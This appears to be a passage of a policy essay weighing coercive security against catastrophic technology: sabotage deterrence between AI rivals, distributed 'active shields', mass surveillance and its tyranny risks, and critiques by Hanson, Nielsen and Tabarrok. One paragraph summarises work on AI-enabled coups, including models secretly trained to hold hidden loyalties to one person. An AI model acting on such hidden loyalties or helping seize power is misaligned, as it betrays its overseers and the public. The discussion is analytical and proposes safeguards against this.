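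A threat to sabotage a rival's data centres is more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because destroying a data centre is much less terrible than destroying a country. But the sabotage has to succeed before the rival has a superintelligence strong enough to prevent it, whereas a submarine can retaliate after its own country's cities have been destroyed.

Sabotage could in principle solve a commitment problem without a war. In Fearon's example, A's new weapon will cut B's share of the territory from 40 to at most 20, and B can expect 30 if it fights first. Suppose B can instead sabotage the weapon with an 80 per cent chance of success, losing the equivalent of 5 whether or not it succeeds. It can then expect 31, slightly more than from a war. If sabotage works only half the time, B can expect only 25 and will prefer to fight.

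*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence will depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. So better computer security, which protects an AI from thieves and terrorists, may also make war between governments more likely.

B also has to know what A is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. A better algorithm is harder to see than a large data centre. A government could miss its rival's breakthrough and act too late, or mistake an ordinary project for a breakthrough and start an unnecessary conflict.

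*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence needs clear red lines that both sides can monitor, such as a ban on training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. Leaders must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. Most past sabotage happened during wars, and destroying data centres would dramatically escalate tensions between the United States and China. Governments may also be too slow to develop the methods they need.

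*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original proposal, argues that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and the right measures could make them less likely to lead to war. This is the best argument for MAIM because it compares an orderly system of threats with a disorderly one instead of with peace.

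Coercive security also requires some of the diplomacy it was supposed to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues say deterrence does not need lengthy treaty talks, but they want clear steps of escalation, transparency and formal understandings between rivals. They do not expect the arrangement to last for decades, so it would have to give governments time to find something better.

The political scientist Michael Mazarr prefers to reduce the fear that would lead a government to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Resilience would help B in Fearon's example. If B could strengthen its defences enough to hold A's future chance of winning to 70 per cent instead of 90, it might still get as much as 40 in a later settlement. B would no longer be certain to lose by waiting, so it would have less reason to attack.

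### Defences with many owners

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler worried about microscopic machines that could copy themselves and spread. He proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would find and disable the dangerous ones the way white blood cells attack an infection. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has extended the idea to biotechnology and robots.

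Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* argues that if technology lets a few people kill everyone, the world needs extremely close monitoring. But if one government does all the monitoring, its failure or corruption could be as disastrous as the attacks it was meant to prevent. The Institute therefore wants many independent owners to run separate parts of a shield, with each part monitoring the others. If one part begins to misuse its power, the rest must be able to combine enough force to stop it.

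Sensors would collect encrypted information about dangerous technologies and reveal it only when it met criteria that everyone had agreed on in advance. Similarly, a trained dog at an airport alerts its handler to explosives without revealing what else is in the bag. Robots might then stop an attack under rules that anyone could inspect.

William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, developed a partial prototype called ThinThread, which would keep people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. Privacy safeguards were evidently possible, but the people in charge were free to reject them.

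Dividing control reduces the danger of abuse only if no owner can do great harm alone. Suppose there are five owners, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming corrupt over some period. If the shield can attack people only when at least three owners agree, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about 0.1 per cent. If each owner's weapons could devastate the world, the chance that at least one owner is corrupt is about 23 per cent. Both figures assume that owners become corrupt independently, but a flaw in software they all use, or an ideology that spreads among them, could corrupt several at once.

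The Foresight Institute acknowledges other weaknesses. The owners could see another owner start an illegal attack, but they might never notice that owner leaking private information, because a system that hides data also hides some kinds of misuse. Dishonest owners could feed the sensors false readings. Dangerous biological work can be done in a small room with ordinary equipment, so the shield might require surveillance inside people's homes.

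The most serious problem may be starting the shield. The first country able to deploy an effective shield could also use the machines to control its rivals, so they would have a reason to attack before the shield was ready. The Institute says it has no simple answer and admits to a "great fear" that the shield would become a permanent military takeover.

Some defences avoid this problem because they can't easily harm anyone. Bostrom recommends promoting better air filters and monitoring of disease outbreaks, for example. An air filter protects people from a virus without anyone having to identify the attacker, and a corrupt government can't use it to arrest its critics. But filters would not stop a nuclear bomb, and nobody knows whether an equally harmless defence exists for every future weapon.

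### Whether force can arrive in time

The pessimist's objection to reform also applies to coercion, because police forces, spy agencies and robot armies are institutions too. The same people, with the same motives, would have to build them before powerful technologies arrive.

| System | What already exists | What is missing | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide preventive policing | Phones, cameras and national police forces | Reliable detection of attacks in preparation, and controls in every country | Every government's, unless one can overrule the rest |
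| Sabotage of AI projects | Spies, cyberweapons and missiles | A clear view of rivals' progress, and red lines that both sides understand | Nobody's to begin with, but the rivals' to keep it stable |
| Active shields | Encryption, sensors and armed drones | Most of the system | All the major military powers', at about the same time |

A pessimist can reply that a few people can use force without waiting for everyone else to agree, as El Salvador's government did when it arrested suspected gang members. One superpower might do the same worldwide. Bostrom accepts that this could be faster than negotiation. In the earlier example of a ten-year response to a new danger, governments spent three years agreeing on rules, so a country that could skip this stage would finish in seven.

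So if the window were, say, eight years long, coercion would work in time and a treaty would come too late. Both would be too late for a four-year window and in time for a twelve-year one. Governments can also save time without coercion by developing inspection equipment before they agree to use it, so the advantage of force may be smaller than it looks.

A single country probably could not impose coercive security without an agreement either. Bostrom notes that it would need an overwhelming advantage in power, which no state has today. A country that sought that advantage would give nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack before it succeeded, and the resulting war might be the catastrophe it meant to prevent. Even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not force the Soviet Union to accept international control of them.

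The pessimist's better answer to the objection about motives is that a single enforcer needs only its own staff to obey, while a treaty among 190 governments may fail if a few of them cheat. This does reduce the number of people who have to behave well, but soldiers and officials obey partly because they expect pay, promotion or punishment, which somebody has to organize reliably. A pessimist who trusts the enforcers to do their jobs is therefore relying on rules to control selfish people, and needs to explain why such rules can work quickly for enforcers but not for anyone else.

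The argument that there is too little time therefore supports using coercive tools that already exist, such as national police, export controls or perhaps the threat of sabotage. It gives much less support to worldwide surveillance, which would take many years to build and might need more agreement than the treaty it was supposed to replace.

### When the guardians become the danger

A system strong enough to stop every attacker could also stop every opponent of the government. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), asked whether totalitarian rule could last indefinitely. He thinks such regimes are most vulnerable when one leader succeeds another. A regime that competes with freer countries has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas to avoid falling behind, and those ideas may weaken their loyalty to the regime. Under a world government, no freer countries would exist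 to provide the competition or the ideas.

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a world government would face no outside threats, so it could survive even if it did great harm. Caplan later suggested at Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of disaster might become the excuse for creating a world government, though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over this.

Tabarrok believes that a global surveillance state would probably cause catastrophes of its own. It would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and the repression could kill enormous numbers of people. It would seek nuclear weapons and powerful AI, and it might look for other dangerous technologies that could strengthen its control. It might also suppress harmless inventions that threatened to make new groups rich and influential. He adds that having the power to solve a problem does not make a government want to solve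 it, since many states subsidize fossil fuels that harm their own citizens.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that Bostrom had said mass surveillance would be necessary in a particular case, when a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, and had never offered it as a general solution. The correction is fair, but Tabarrok's worries about the guardians would still apply in that case.

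Surveillance can also create a risk of tyranny, which accumulates over time just as the risk of catastrophe does. Suppose surveillance cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent but creates a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. The chance of escaping both for a century is then about 55 per cent, compared with 37 per cent without surveillance. If the yearly chance of tyranny is 1 per cent, the figure falls to 33 per cent, which is worse than having no surveillance. Nobody has reliable estimates of either risk, and a tyranny that eventually collapses is less serious than a permanent one.

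Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI might change that. Bostrom notes that the plotters in the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 controlled all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. The Foresight Institute calls this kind of reluctance friction and warns that automated enforcement lacks it. Engineers could try to build machines that refuse illegal orders, but that would take longer than deploying obedient ones.

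Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him even after governments adopt them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, that several institutions have access to the best systems, and that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally.

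These dangers could also make repression deadlier. Bostrom points out that killing much of the population would normally cause revolts and wreck the economy, so even a ruthless ruler has a reason not to do it. An AI police force and robot workers could remove both deterrents. He also notes that a ruler this secure would have less to gain from killing people, and that automation could make it cheap to give everyone a high standard of living. People's survival would then depend much more on what the ruler wanted.

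Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must approve each use, and so that officials see only the information they need. A government could also build the system but leave most of it switched off until a danger appeared. He recognizes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on. But he argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one built in a panic. That is plausible if governments would otherwise rush to build one after an attack. If the attack never came, they would have created the means of oppression without needing to.

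David Brin, a science fiction writer, proposed letting everyone see everything that happens in public, which would make it harder for officials to hide abuse. The Foresight Institute objects that this would destroy privacy, and that powerful organizations could analyse the recordings far better than ordinary citizens could. As a smaller step, it suggests that armed drones and other machines that can kill should record what they do, and that the public should eventually see the footage, perhaps after twenty years. That is a long wait for a victim's family, but the Institute hopes that people could shorten the delay once governments had accepted the principle.

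### Hanson's and Nielsen's criticisms

Hanson's main reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but sets aside most of its costs as already well known. Future technology could create new costs too, so Hanson thinks researchers should look for them as hard as they look for new benefits. Bostrom does mention several costs, including the danger that a world government would never allow experiments that might reveal a better system. He never presented his paper as a complete case for surveillance, and Hanson's criticism is still a good reason not to treat it as one.

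Hanson also doubts that individuals are becoming more destructive, and says he has seen no data showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg looked at the theoretical killing power of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do. Nuclear weapons are vastly more powerful than rifles, but they also cost far more and need large teams.

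These observations weaken the claim that easy mass destruction is already approaching, but they are less useful for predicting a sudden discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but in his example the inhabitants could have studied centuries of records without finding any trend towards disaster.

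Hanson also complains that extreme cases make bad law, because it is difficult to weigh a very unlikely disaster that calls for more government against another that calls for less. The best answer is to match the precaution to the evidence. People insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down, but they do not hire a guard to watch every room all night. Similarly, a small chance of an engineered pandemic justifies better laboratory security long before it justifies making everyone wear a camera.

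Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than Hanson does, but he is also very reluctant to accept the Panopticon. He asks whether people could design surveillance that stopped catastrophes while leaving everyone at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means very strong practical safeguards, not a mathematical proof. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight, have seldom shared their work among organizations with different motives, and have faced little competition. Nielsen finds this encouraging because reformers have hardly tried these safeguards, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

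He also points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet the company seems to have done people relatively little harm. This is only slightly reassuring, because Apple can't imprison its customers, and they can buy a different phone or take the company to court. The operators of a worldwide Panopticon would have police powers and no competitors, and nobody could opt out.

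Nielsen does not say how to build his system, and he leaves open whether it is possible. In the meantime, Bostrom would start with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials, checking who buys them, and making it easier for scientists to report wrongdoing. Tabarrok, who rejects the Panopticon completely, still thinks that policing risky technologies moderately more might reduce some of the worst dangers without creating a global state.
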